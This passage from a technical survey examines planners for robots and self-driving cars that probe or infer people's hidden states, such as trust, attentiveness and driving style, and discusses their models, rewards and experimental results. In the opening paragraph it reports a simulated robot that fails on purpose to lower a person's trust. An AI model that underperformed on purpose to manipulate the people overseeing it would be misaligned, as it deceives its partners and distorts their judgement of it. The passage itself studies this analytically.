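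The robot shows this odd behaviour because attempting the glass has an expected reward of −7.8, against 0 if the person takes over. Three deliberate failures lose 0.9 in reward, so they are worthwhile if they raise the chance of a takeover by about 12 percentage points. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36, compared with −1.65 for one that maximised trust. However, the simulated people respond to deliberate failures as they would to accidental ones. Chen and colleagues assume that people do not expect the robot to deceive them, and a partner who noticed the trick might react differently.

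### Revealing a hidden state and changing it

Chen and colleagues define exploration as actions that "reveal and change" the person's trust, which are two distinct effects. The merging car's average belief was still 0.6 after a nudge because the nudge did not change the driver's type. An action that changes the hidden state also shifts the average belief.

Suppose that the person's trust in the robot is equally likely to be high or low, and the robot reaches for the can. A person with high trust lets it continue 90% of the time, and one with low trust 30%. If the robot then succeeds, a person with low trust has a 40% chance of switching to high. When the person lets the robot continue, the probability of high trust rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the success that follows raises it to 0.85. When the person steps in, the probability falls to about 0.13, and trust itself does not change. The average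 of the two final probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 0.56. The rise of 0.06 from the starting value is the robot's influence on trust, while most of the gap between 0.85 and 0.13 is information about the trust the person already had.

Even with an explicit model, it is hard to separate the value a plan gains by learning the person's trust from the value it gains by influencing that trust. The robot can change trust only if the person lets it act, and whether they let it act is also what reveals their trust. Learning is also worth more when the robot can influence trust. Before Chen and colleagues allowed deliberate failures, the simulated robot with the unreliable grip went straight for the glass, because trust is lowest at the start. It began using the can to test trust once it had a way to lower excessive trust, and so could act on what it learned, and once the bottles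 were worth less.

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the robot gained a person's trust or already had it. If someone lets the robot handle the glass without intervening after three successful bottles, those successes may have increased their trust, or the person may have trusted it from the start. Separating the two would take an independent measure of trust before and after, such as the questionnaires Chen and colleagues used, and a comparison planner that models the robot's influence on the person but does not anticipate future observations.

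The distinction also creates a problem for rewarding information gain. A robot could reduce its uncertainty about trust by succeeding at easy tasks until nearly everyone trusted it completely. The entropy of its belief would fall partly because people had become more alike. A planner that optimises only task reward has no incentive to reduce uncertainty for its own sake, although it will still influence people whenever the model predicts a benefit.

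### The price of solving the whole problem

Sadigh and colleagues note that most planners for human partners give up active information gathering to save computation, and they single out the table-carrying robot as an exception. Like the trust planner, it plans over its future beliefs using SARSOP, an algorithm that approximates the optimal policy by concentrating on beliefs the robot is likely to reach. SARSOP can handle hundreds of thousands of states when most of the state is directly observable, as it is here.

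The table-carrying task is small enough to stay well within that limit. The observable part consists of the table's angle and the strategies that the person and robot followed in the last three steps, which together have 734 combinations. With five possible values of α, this gives 3,670 states. Finer time steps increase the number of states only in proportion, but a longer memory increases the number of possible histories exponentially. With two strategies, there are 64 histories for a memory of three steps and 1,024 for five. A third strategy would raise the three-step figure to 729.

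The actions also have to be few. The table-carrying robot turns the table by a fixed amount in either direction, and the trust planner picks one of at most five objects, whereas Javdani's arm chooses a speed and direction for its hand in continuous space. Dividing each of the arm's six kinds of movement into ten positions would give a million arm positions, before including anything about the user. Later trust planners compromise in different ways. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) adds the partners' intentions and capabilities to the model and uses an online solver, which plans from the current belief instead of preparing a policy in advance. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies a trust POMDP to robot motion, but keeps the seven-point scale and a finite set of actions.

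More computing power would help the robot handle more states, but it wouldn't help choose what those states represent. Nikolaidis and colleagues chose the five levels of adaptability and the two strategies by hand, and told the robot which strategy was better. In the journal version, they describe the policy as optimal under the assumed model of human behaviour. Chen and colleagues concede that a single number for trust may be too crude, since people can trust a robot with one kind of task and not another. The robot will also assign a value of α to someone who would turn the table if told why, or who wants to put it down for a moment, even though no value describes them.

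## A car that nudges into a driver's lane to learn whether they are attentive

A car on a motorway moves continuously, so it cannot use SARSOP to plan over its future beliefs as the table-carrying robot did. Sadigh and colleagues kept the motion continuous and used explicit dual control, rewarding their car for reducing its uncertainty about a driver.

### A reward for a sharper belief

The hidden state φ is the driver's style. In the experiments it has two values, attentive and distracted, and does not change during an encounter. The information reward for each step is the fall in the entropy of the car's belief b:

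r_info = H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁), where H(b) = −Σ b(φ) log b(φ)

The car uses model predictive control (MPC) to plan N actions ahead. When it adds up the rewards over a plan, the intermediate entropies cancel and leave H(b₀) − H(b_N). H(b₀) is the same for every plan, so the most informative plan is the one with the lowest expected entropy at the end. The available reward shrinks as the car becomes more certain, from at most 1 bit at a belief of 0.5 to at most 0.08 bits at a belief of 0.99.

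With only this reward, the car would have no reason to avoid a collision. Sadigh and colleagues therefore add the car's ordinary reward, r_goal, which covers the task and safety:

r = H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁) + λ r_goal

The weight λ multiplies the task reward, r_goal, so a smaller λ means more probing. The researchers chose its value by experiment. The car calculates r_goal from its current belief, as a passive planner would, and only the entropy term accounts for what it might learn later.

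### Predicting the driver's reaction

To forecast its belief, the car must predict how each type of driver would respond to a plan. Two drivers reacting to each other are playing a game, and Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, gives two reasons for not solving it as one. The game is intractable when states and actions are continuous, and people tend not to follow equilibrium strategies in everyday tasks. Sadigh and colleagues assume instead that the driver sees the car's whole plan u_R in advance and chooses the best response to it:

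u_H*(φ) = the u_H that maximises R_H^φ(x₀, u_R, u_H)

R_H^φ is the total reward over the plan for a driver of type φ starting from the physical state x₀. A later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the arrangement as a leader–follower game in which the car leads and the driver never tries to influence it.

A driver who knows the whole plan can brake before the car starts to move over, whereas a real driver can react only to what has already happened. A real driver who had noticed that these cars back off from anyone who holds speed could also bluff by holding speed on purpose, and the model would classify them as distracted. The model's distracted driver is odd too, since they know the car's plan as well as the attentive driver does. Sadigh and colleagues modeled this driver by reducing the weight on avoiding collisions in a reward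 function learned from simulator driving, so the model treats someone looking at a phone as someone who cares less about crashing.

For the belief update, they use the noisily rational model:

P(u_H | x, u_R, φ) ∝ exp(R_H^φ(x, u_R, u_H))

The update allows for noise in the driver's behaviour but the forecast does not, because within a plan each type of driver always makes the best response. The car therefore overestimates how much it will learn. Suppose its belief is 0.5 and a plan contains three weak tests, each of which identifies the driver's type correctly 70% of the time. If all three results were correct, as the plan assumes, the belief in the right type would reach 0.93, a gain of 0.62 bits. Real results would often disagree, so the average gain would be only 0.31 bits, half the forecast.

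### The gradient through the driver's response

The car cannot compare every possible sequence of steering and acceleration. It starts with a candidate plan and improves it by following the gradient of the expected reward, using L-BFGS, a standard method for smooth optimisation problems. The difficulty is that any change to the plan also changes the driver's best response. For each type of driver, the chain rule gives

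dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_R)

where R_R is the car's total reward over the plan. The car averages this over the types, weighted by its belief. The last factor is the amount by which the driver's best response shifts when the plan shifts slightly. The car could estimate it by changing each input a little and solving the driver's problem again every time, but that would be slow.

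Implicit differentiation gets the same factor from a single solution. At the driver's best response, the slope of the driver's own reward is zero, so ∂R_H/∂u_H = 0. When the plan changes, the driver moves to a new best response, where the slope is again zero. Differentiating this condition with respect to u_R gives

(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)(∂u_H*/∂u_R) + ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R = 0

and therefore

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ (∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R)

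To apply the formula with one input on each side, suppose the car moves a fraction u of the way into the lane, and a driver travelling at 30 m/s chooses a speed v to maximise −(v − 30)² − k(v − 30 + 10u)². The first term favours keeping speed, and the second, weighted by k, favours slowing down to make room, by 10 m/s if the car comes all the way over. The second derivative with respect to v is −2(1 + k) and the mixed derivative with respect to v and u is −20k, so the best speed changes by −10k/(1 + k) for each unit of u. An attentive driver with k = 4 slows by 8 m/s for a full intrusion, and a distracted one with k = 0.25 slows by 2 m/s. The difference between the two types is 0.6 m/s if the car moves a tenth of the way over and 3 m/s if it moves halfway, which is much easier to detect. The entropy term therefore favours moving further into the lane, and only the task reward limits how far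 the car goes.

The formula applies only to small shifts around one smooth optimum. An attentive driver might avoid the car by braking or by speeding up, and both can be locally optimal. The gradient is computed only around the response already found, so it doesn't provide a comparison between the two.

### Three manoeuvres and eight drivers

Sadigh and colleagues tested the method in three scenarios, comparing it with a passive car that optimised only collision avoidance.

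| Scenario | Passive car | Active car | Attentive driver | Distracted driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring lanes on a highway | stays in its lane | nudges into the driver's lane | slows down or speeds up to avoid it | may hold speed and get closer |
| Driver behind, same lane | drives straight on | brakes | slows and keeps a distance | struggles to keep a safe distance |
| Intersection | waits | inches forward | slows down | does not slow down |

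The first tests used simulated drivers who behaved exactly as the response model predicts. The active car always ended with a more accurate belief about the driver than the passive car, which sometimes settled on the wrong driver type.

The researchers then recruited eight people aged 21 to 26, each with at least two years' driving experience, to drive in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant encountered both the active and the passive car, once while paying attention to the road and once while playing a game on a phone, in an order that varied between participants. Throughout each drive, the researchers recorded the probability the car assigned to the driver being attentive.

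That probability averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. These averages combine the active and passive cars, so they show that the belief tracked the truth but not that probing helped. The evidence that it helped comes from comparing the two cars. The active car gave attentive drivers a higher probability than the passive car did and distracted drivers a lower one, and both differences were statistically significant. However, the test statistics were very large for a study of eight people (the F value for the combined effect of car and driver was 1,444.8), which suggests that the analysis counted many moments from the same drive as separate evidence. Moments from one drive resemble each other, so the results are less certain than the reported p-values imply.

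The recorded paths show how the active car learned more. When it nudged in or braked, attentive drivers kept further away than distracted ones, and at the intersection they tended to slow down and let it through. With the passive car, the two groups drove much the same way. If the driver seemed distracted, the active car moved back into its own lane, braked less sharply, or stopped at the intersection and even reversed to make room. These retreats came from combining the updated belief with the penalty for collisions, without anyone programming them.

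The study measured only how well the car estimated the driver's state, not whether the car got anywhere sooner or more safely. In the scenarios tested, the car had little use for that knowledge beyond probing safely. Sadigh and colleagues say they do not claim a better solution to the full POMDP. They also note that probing might turn a defensive driver into an aggressive one, although their model assumes that a driver's style is fixed.

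In the journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) make the stronger claim that active information gathering also improves efficiency. They report another efficiency gain, which needs no probing, from planning with a driver model learned in advance instead of treating people as moving obstacles. Comparing the whole system with an ordinary self-driving car would mix the two gains. To isolate the benefit of probing, the passive car has to have the same response model as the active one, as it did in the 2016 study.

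### What the weight hides

The weight λ sets how much task reward one bit of information is worth, but the problem doesn't determine what λ should be. If a designer measures delay in minutes instead of seconds, or computes entropy with a different logarithm base, the same λ can make the car behave differently. The right λ also changes over time. Knowing whether a driver is attentive may be very useful just before a merge, but it is useless once the two cars have separated. Sadigh and colleagues point to existing techniques for adapting λ over time, but they used a value chosen by experiment.

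λ multiplies the whole task reward, so it scales the penalty for collisions along with the penalty for delay. Lowering λ to make the car probe more also makes it more likely to risk a collision, unless a separate rule enforces safety.

As in the merge, tuning cannot stop the reward from favoring information that would not affect any decision. The study's highway scenario is close to such a case. The passive car stays in its lane and has no reason to leave it, while the active car disturbs another driver to learn something useful mainly for further probing. This was a reasonable way to study estimation, but a car on a public road would need a better reason to disturb a driver.

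### Entropy rewards in discrete POMDPs

Like other simple forms of MPC, the car's planner scores fixed sequences of actions. A POMDP solver can choose later actions based on the driver's response, but the standard solvers cannot use an entropy reward. They rely on rewards that depend on the state and the action, which keep the optimal value over a fixed number of steps piecewise linear in the belief, as in the merge. An entropy reward breaks this property because entropy is a curved function of the belief.

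In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (2010), Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues introduced the ρ-POMDP, in which the reward can be a function of the belief itself. They proved that if this function is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, the optimal value is convex too. Negative entropy is convex, with a minimum of −1 bit at a belief of 0.5 and a maximum of 0 at beliefs of 0 and 1. A solver can therefore approximate the curve with straight lines that touch it from below, and then proceed much as it would for an ordinary POMDP.

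For example, if the lines touch at beliefs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the approximation at a belief of 0.7 is −1, while the true value is −0.88. A fourth line touching at 0.7 removes that error. Adding more lines can make the approximation as close as needed, but requires more computation.

Suppose the robot had to announce a probability for each type of driver, and its score was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true type. Each of these straight lines is the expected score from one fixed announcement, such as "90% attentive". The robot's best announcement would be its own belief, and its expected score would then be exactly the negative entropy of that belief. An entropy reward therefore measures the value of information correctly for a robot whose job is to forecast driver types, but the merging car needs to know only whether the probability of yielding is above or below 0.714.

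Other researchers have adapted faster planning methods to belief-dependent rewards. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) uses tree search, which samples possible futures instead of computing a complete solution, and includes a proof that one of its algorithms converges. Better solvers correct mistakes in forecasting the belief and in planning around later responses, but they still optimise whatever reward the designer chose.

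### Learning for a later manoeuvre

Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, had the car act on what it learned and measured the effect on traffic. They also changed the information reward so that the car looks for actions that would change its belief as much as possible. They measured this change by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average.

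The Jensen-Shannon reward differs from an entropy reward when the car finds out that it was wrong. Suppose the car is 90% sure that a driver is attentive, and an unexpected reaction reduces this to 50%. Entropy rises by 0.53 bits, so the outcome is a loss under an entropy reward. Under the Jensen-Shannon reward, it is a gain of 0.15 bits because the belief has changed. Wang and colleagues describe this approach as choosing the action that most challenges the car's current belief.

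The car alternates between five seconds of passive observation and five seconds of probing, with an added safety term whose weight was again set by trial. After probing, it settles on a single estimate of the driver's preference and plans as if that estimate were correct (certainty equivalence), without tracking how wrong it might be.

In the first simulated scenario, a driver who wants to travel at 25 m/s is following the autonomous car at 20 m/s. After 50 seconds, a passive car's most likely estimate of the driver's preferred speed is 19.86 m/s, as if the driver were content to follow. The probing car's estimate is 23.56 m/s. Wang and colleagues set the car to slow down and block the driver when its estimate exceeds 23 m/s, which induces the driver to move into the faster lane. Only the probing car does this, and the driver's speed rises by 20.04%.

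In the second scenario, the lane is ending and the autonomous car merges first, then slows to open a gap for the driver behind. The passive car estimates that the driver wants a gap of 108.62 m, and the probing car estimates 48.27 m. The probing car therefore opens a smaller gap, which takes less braking and accelerating. Total control effort falls by 40.36% for the autonomous car, 14.33% for the driver and 37.66% for the surrounding traffic. Wang and colleagues compare the probing estimate with an average of 42.18 m from highway data. But the settings of their simulated driver imply a desired gap of 32 m when both cars travel at 20 m/s, so the estimate may be further off than the highway average suggests.

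These results show that probing can improve a task, which the 2016 study did not test. But they come from one simulated driver in each scenario, and from passive cars whose steady driving hid the preference they were meant to estimate. A simple rule, such as speeding up for a few seconds to see whether the driver follows, might have done as well. The reward also still does not depend on the decision. The car needs to know whether the preferred speed is above 23 m/s, but it can receive as much reward for distinguishing 15 from 18 m/s as for distinguishing 22 from 24 m/s.

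### From one driver to a crowd

A robot moving through a crowd also has to choose whom to test. In *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025) add up the expected reduction in entropy for everyone the robot can see. The robot estimates each person's personality, described by three scores from the psychologist Hans Eysenck's theory, from how they walk around others. Ji and colleagues hope eventually to use the method in diagnosing autism.

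Solving an optimisation problem for every person would be too slow, so they trained a neural network to predict how someone with a given personality would move. The robot samples possible paths, predicts the crowd's reactions to each, updates its beliefs as if those reactions had happened, and picks the path with the lowest combined cost. They report that the 2016 method takes about 0.3 seconds to plan five steps around one person, while their method plans ten steps in 0.075 seconds for one person and 0.463 seconds for thirty.

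Some of that speed comes from a cruder forecast. Sadigh and colleagues' car predicts a separate reaction for each type of driver, while the crowd robot predicts only one reaction per person, based on the average personality under its belief. If someone is equally likely to be shy or aggressive, the robot predicts how a person halfway between would move, even if hardly anyone is like that. This forecast leaves out the difference between shy and aggressive reactions, which is what makes a test informative.

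In simulation, the active robot still reduced the error in its personality estimates by 29.2% on average compared with a passive one, and the entropy of its beliefs by 79.9%. With five people walking around a ring-shaped space, the active robot became almost completely certain, with an entropy of 0.003 against 2.931 for the passive robot, but its error was still 2.195 against 2.834. Some error was unavoidable because the robot chose from a fixed set of representative personalities and the simulation added noise to people's movements. But rewarding low entropy is risky because the reward depends only on the robot's own belief, so the robot can get it by becoming confident even when it is wrong.

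The advantage of probing also shrank as the crowd grew. With one person in the ring, the active robot had 2,029 close encounters and the passive robot 82. With 100 people, the passive robot had slightly more encounters than the active one, and the difference in entropy was much smaller (1.191 against 0.588). People in a dense crowd react to each other, so the robot learns a lot just by being there. In sparse crowds, the passive robot rarely met anyone, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of approaching people at all.

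Ji and colleagues also tested the robot with 20 people, each of whom steered a figure through a simulated crowd. The robot's estimates correlated moderately with the results of a personality questionnaire (rank correlation 0.47). It correctly classified 14 of the 20 participants as aggressive or shy, while assigning everyone to the larger group would have been right for 11. When asked whether any other figure had behaved unacceptably, 80% of participants said no, although the researchers had made the robot less assertive for this test.

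The same participants then watched videos of simulated crowds and judged the personalities of highlighted figures. They were right 81.5% of the time when the crowd included an active robot and 63.9% when it included a passive one. This is better evidence for probing than a fall in the robot's own entropy, because the viewers did not use the robot's response model. The reactions the robot provoked must therefore have been informative in themselves. It remains unclear whether real pedestrians' reactions would reveal as much as those of the simulated figures.

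### Directed information

Each of these methods derives its information reward for a particular model of the person and a particular way of updating the belief. In 2026, Palafox and colleagues proposed a general version based on directed information, a measure introduced by the information theorist James Massey. Mutual information between a whole sequence of beliefs and a whole sequence of observations ignores the order of events, although a later belief cannot influence an earlier observation. Directed information counts, at each step, only what has happened so far. The reward over a plan is

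Σ [ h(oᵢ₊₁ | all observations and actions so far) − h(oᵢ₊₁ | oᵢ, uᵢ, θᵢ) ]

where h is entropy for continuous quantities, o an observation, u an action and θ the unknown parameters. The first term measures how unpredictable the next observation is. The second measures how unpredictable it would remain if the robot knew the parameters. An action scores well when the outcome is uncertain because of the robot's ignorance, and scores nothing when it is uncertain only because of noise.

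Palafox and colleagues prove that their reward reduces to the usual mutual-information reward under four assumptions: the robot observes the physical state fully, its belief is a bell curve, the effect of the parameters on motion is approximately linear, and the belief stays the same throughout the plan. The last assumption matters most for probing, because a planner that keeps its belief fixed counts some information twice. In the simple system from the dual-control literature where the controller observes θu plus noise, the mutual-information reward for one step is ½ log₂(1 + Pu²), where P is the variance of the belief and the noise has a variance of 1. With P = 1, an input of u = 1 gives half a bit. Two such inputs give a full bit if the planner keeps P fixed. But the first input halves the variance, so the second provides less information and the true total is 0.79 bits.

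The general reward avoids this double counting but is harder to compute, and the experiments use only the mutual-information version. They cover a simple linear system, a pendulum and two pursuit games in which an evader learns what its pursuer is optimising. In all four, putting more weight on information gave more accurate parameter estimates and better predictions of new data. The agents' models had the correct structure in every case, and no people took part. In the last pursuit game, even the passive agent learned more than one acting at random. Palafox and colleagues suggest that the actions that served the task there were also informative, which is another case of accidental learning. The designer still has to set the weight on information by hand.

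## Freeway lane changes: measuring what knowledge of other drivers is worth

Choosing a weight on information would be easier if designers knew how much knowledge of other drivers could improve a car's driving. *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017) estimates this in simulation by comparing a car that is given the exact behavior of every nearby driver with one that assumes all drivers are alike. *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) repeats the comparison with more planners and a better search algorithm, and also tests the effect of an incorrect driver model. None of the planners in either paper receives a reward for information, so any probing has to come from the task reward alone.

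### The task and the drivers

The car starts in the rightmost lane of a four-lane freeway and has to reach the leftmost, as quickly as possible in the 2017 study and within 1,000 m (about half a minute at freeway speed) in the 2020 study. Every 0.75 seconds it picks one of up to ten actions. Nine combine a choice of speed (slower, the same or faster) with a choice of lane (left, right or the same), and the tenth is braking. The researchers removed any action that would lead to a crash, so they measured safety by hard braking, meaning any vehicle decelerating at more than 4 m/s². The 2020 study also counted a run as unsafe if any vehicle fell below 15 m/s.

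The car observes every position and speed exactly. The hidden state consists of eight parameters for each driver. Five belong to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a vehicle's acceleration, and three belong to MOBIL, a lane-changing model.

| Parameter | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed (m/s) | 27.8 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
| Desired time gap to the vehicle ahead (s) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
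| Gap in stationary traffic (m) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Desired deceleration (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Politeness when changing lanes | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Braking a lane change may force on the driver behind (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Gain in acceleration needed to change lanes (m/s²) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Most of these values come from Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*. Sunberg and colleagues adjusted some of them so that the normal driver falls exactly halfway between the extremes. For example, they raised the timid driver's time gap from 1.8 to 2.0 seconds. The simulation draws each driver's values uniformly from the range between the timid and aggressive columns.

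For a driver moving at the same speed v as the vehicle ahead, the IDM gives an acceleration of

a [ 1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − ((g₀ + Tv)/g)² ]

where a is the maximum acceleration, v₀ the desired speed, g₀ the gap in stationary traffic, T the desired time gap and g the actual gap. Take two drivers travelling at 30 m/s who are normal in every respect except that one wants a time gap of 1 second and the other 2 seconds. On a clear road both accelerate at 0.48 m/s², so the car cannot tell them apart. If the car moves in 40 m ahead of them, the first brakes at 0.4 m/s² and the second at 2.9 m/s². At 30 m the figures are 1.1 and 5.5 m/s², and the second counts as a hard brake. The car therefore needs to know the time gap before it takes a 30 m opening, but it can learn it only by watching the driver follow somebody.

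### An upper bound and two baselines

The omniscient planner is given all eight parameters of every driver, so only random variation in their acceleration remains unpredictable. The 2017 baseline treats every driver as normal. Sunberg and colleagues ran both planners with a range of penalties on hard braking and plotted the average time to reach the lane against the average number of hard brakes. Comparing the curves avoids deciding how many seconds a hard brake is worth.

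At an average of 0.5 hard brakes per run, the omniscient planner reached the lane 9.0 seconds sooner than the baseline, a 50% reduction. At an average time of 10 seconds, it caused 0.40 fewer hard brakes per run, also a 50% reduction. No method of inferring the drivers' parameters should improve on the baseline by more than this. The limit is approximate because the omniscient planner relies on a search that may miss the best action.

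Part of the gap comes from planning for a single driver type, not from lacking knowledge. In the merge example, knowing the driver's type would have cut the certainty-equivalent car's expected cost by 8, but the car could have achieved 3.2 of that reduction without observing anything, by averaging over the two types instead of assuming one. A car that assumes everyone is normal also plans for only one type.

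The 2020 study therefore added a second baseline, which accounts for differences between drivers but doesn't infer any individual driver's parameters. It plans as though each driver's parameters were redrawn at every step, which overestimates the risk. Suppose a fifth of drivers would brake hard if the car moved in ahead of them, and the manoeuvre lasts five steps. If a driver's parameters stay fixed, the chance of a problem is 20%. If they are redrawn at every step, the chance of at least one problem rises to 67%. This baseline is therefore too cautious, whereas the first is overconfident.

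### Tree search when no observation repeats

All the planners used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures by simulating them one at a time. When the drivers' parameters are uncertain, each simulation starts by sampling their values from the belief. The search then works down the tree, choosing the car's actions while the driver models simulate the other drivers' reactions, and adds the total reward to a running average for each action it tried. At each point, it picks the action with the highest average reward plus a bonus of c√(ln N / n), where N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and c is a constant. The bonus shrinks as n grows, so the search concentrates on promising actions without dropping the others too early. In the 2020 study, the car ran 1,000 simulations, took the best first action, and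 then searched again.

The belief is a particle filter, a collection of complete guesses at a driver's parameters. The 2020 version kept 5,000 guesses for each driver. At every step, the filter predicts what a driver with each set of parameters would do and gives more weight to guesses whose predicted speed was close to the speed the car observed. Guesses that predicted the wrong lane keep only a twentieth of their weight. The filter then draws a new collection from the old one in proportion to the weights.

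Because speeds are continuous, two simulations never produce exactly the same ones, so each simulation starts a new branch and the tree never grows beyond its first layer. Progressive widening solves this by limiting an action to about kNᵅ outcomes after N tries and sending later simulations down existing branches. With the 2020 settings (k = 4.5, α = 0.1), an action has about seven outcomes after 100 tries and nine after 1,000.

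Widening alone creates another problem. In POMCP-DPW, the algorithm behind the 2017 freeway results, each branch contains only the one sampled state that created it, so below that branch the search plans as if it knew every driver's parameters. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017) identified this problem in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*. They proved that a slightly modified version of POMCP-DPW converges to the QMDP values, so running that version longer does not fix the problem.

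POMCPOW, the replacement for POMCP-DPW, keeps every sampled state that passes through a branch and weights it by how likely the branch's observation is given that state. Suppose the observed braking is three times as likely for one sampled driver as for another. POMCPOW continues with a belief of 75% in the first and 25% in the second, while POMCP-DPW continues with only the driver that created the branch.

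### How the planners compared

In their 2020 study, Sunberg and Kochenderfer ran 5,000 simulations for each planner at each of five penalties for unsafe driving. They measured how often the car reached the left lane in time and how often anything unsafe happened on the way.

| Planner | How it treats the drivers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-driver baseline | everyone is normal | often reaches the lane, with many unsafe runs |
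| Cautious baseline | parameters change at random every step | safe, but never reaches the lane in more than 80% of runs |
| Mean state | the belief's average is true | usually better than both baselines, still overconfident |
| QMDP | averages over the belief, assumes certainty after one step | better than mean state, except where parameters are closely linked |
| POMCPOW | stays uncertain throughout the plan | equals or beats QMDP |
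| Omniscient | all parameters known | equals or beats every other planner |

Compared with the two baselines, POMCPOW typically either halved the rate of unsafe runs or raised the success rate by 50%.

A car with a wrong model of other drivers can't always make up for it by being careful. Some of the overconfident planners became less safe when the penalty on unsafe driving went up. Sunberg and Kochenderfer suggest that the stricter penalty made these planners hang back and spend longer on the road, where they met more situations that their poor models could not predict. Hard brakes per kilometre fell, which supports this explanation.

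### Passive inference or planning to learn?

The 2017 study compared the baseline with two planners that estimate drivers' parameters. The certainty-equivalent planner plans as if the most heavily weighted guess in its particle filter were correct. It did little better than the baseline when the eight parameters were independent. The other planner, POMCP-DPW, closed about half the gap between the baseline and the omniscient planner. Since POMCP-DPW behaves like QMDP, the car probably achieved that improvement by passive inference alone.

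The resemblance to QMDP also shows up in experiments. In one of Sunberg and Kochenderfer's test problems, an agent must visit a well-lit area to find out where it is before heading for its target. POMCP-DPW scored −7.3 and QMDP −6.4, because both headed straight for the target, while POMCPOW scored 56.1. The same paper includes a version of the lane-changing task, in which planning to learn made hardly any difference. POMCPOW scored 30.9 and POMCP-DPW 29.6, which are statistically indistinguishable given standard errors of 0.9 each. DESPOT, a solver that plans with a small number of sampled scenarios, scored highest at 36.0 despite having the same single-state problem as POMCP-DPW, so better search helped more on this task than a richer belief.

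Sunberg and Kochenderfer explain that the car doesn't need to sacrifice performance to gather information here. It has to move in front of people anyway to cross three lanes, and their braking then reveals the parameters that matter, so this is another case of accidental learning. The models also offer few ways to probe other drivers. The car can't make the kind of nudge Sadigh and colleagues' car used, because none of its ten actions edges towards a lane line, and a nudge would reveal nothing anyway, because an IDM driver reacts only to the vehicle ahead.

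In one case in the 2020 study, again with independent parameters, POMCPOW clearly beat QMDP. The gap between them is an upper limit on what planning to learn contributed, because some of it may be due to caution. QMDP plans as if it will know every driver's parameters after one step, so it may start a lane change that is safe only if that assumption is true. POMCPOW plans as if it will remain partly uncertain, so it leaves more room. Bar-Shalom and Tse separated these two effects in their cost formula, but neither freeway study does. That would require a third planner that treats each driver's parameters as hidden for the whole plan but assumes it will learn nothing from the drivers' reactions. Its advantage over QMDP would measure the effect of caution, and POMCPOW's advantage over it would measure the value of expecting to learn.

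### When one trait reveals the others

How much the car can learn by watching depends on whether a driver's traits are correlated. Both studies tested drivers whose eight parameters were independent, drivers whose parameters all followed from a single level of aggressiveness, and an intermediate case with a correlation of 0.75.

Cars on a freeway spend most of their time near their desired speed, so that parameter is easy to estimate. If aggressiveness determines all of a driver's parameters, a planner can infer the rest from desired speed. For example, a driver who wants to travel at 36.1 m/s, three-quarters of the way from timid to aggressive, must want a time gap of 1.25 seconds. When parameters were linked this way, both of the 2017 planners that estimated them matched the omniscient planner. In the 2020 study, mean state, QMDP and POMCPOW all came close to the omniscient planner, with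 no significant difference between them. With independent parameters, the same driver's time gap could be anything from 1 to 2 seconds. QMDP then beat mean state and POMCPOW beat QMDP, but the omniscient planner remained well ahead of all three.

The value of a sophisticated planner therefore depends on how strongly real drivers' parameters are correlated, which neither study measured. Knowing a driver's desired speed removes about a third of the spread in each other parameter if the correlation is 0.75, but only about 3% if it is 0.25. When traffic researchers fitted the IDM to individual drivers in recorded Californian motorway traffic, no two parameters had a correlation stronger than about 0.25. Errors in fitting each driver would weaken the measured correlations, so the true ones may be stronger, but real traffic could well be closer to the hard case (0.25) than the easy one (0.75).

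*Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction* (2020) applies a similar particle filter to recorded highway traffic. The filter's estimates converge as it processes more of each driver's path, but they cover only the driver's desired speed and how random their driving is. These estimates would reveal little about how a driver reacts to a car moving into the lane ahead of them, unless that reaction is linked to desired speed or randomness.

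### Planning with the wrong drivers

In most of these experiments, the simulated drivers came from the population that the planner assumed. Sunberg and Kochenderfer also tested two kinds of mismatch. In the first, QMDP and POMCPOW assumed either no correlation or full correlation between the parameters, while the true correlation varied. Performance declined only gradually, although assuming full correlation did help when it was true.

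The second test changed the range of drivers while the planners kept their original assumptions. When the true range was twice as wide, desired time gaps ran from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, but the planners still expected 1 to 2. Their success rates fell sharply, and they fell further behind the omniscient planner. When the true range was narrower than expected, they lost almost no performance. Sunberg and Kochenderfer conclude that designers should start with a wider range of possible drivers than they expect to meet. If the range is too narrow, the particle filter can reject thousands of bad guesses but starts with none that fits a driver who keeps half a second behind the car in front.

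Both tests changed only the parameter values in the driver models. The simulated drivers still followed the IDM and MOBIL, and each kept the same driving style throughout. Sunberg and Kochenderfer call the driver model the main weakness of their study.

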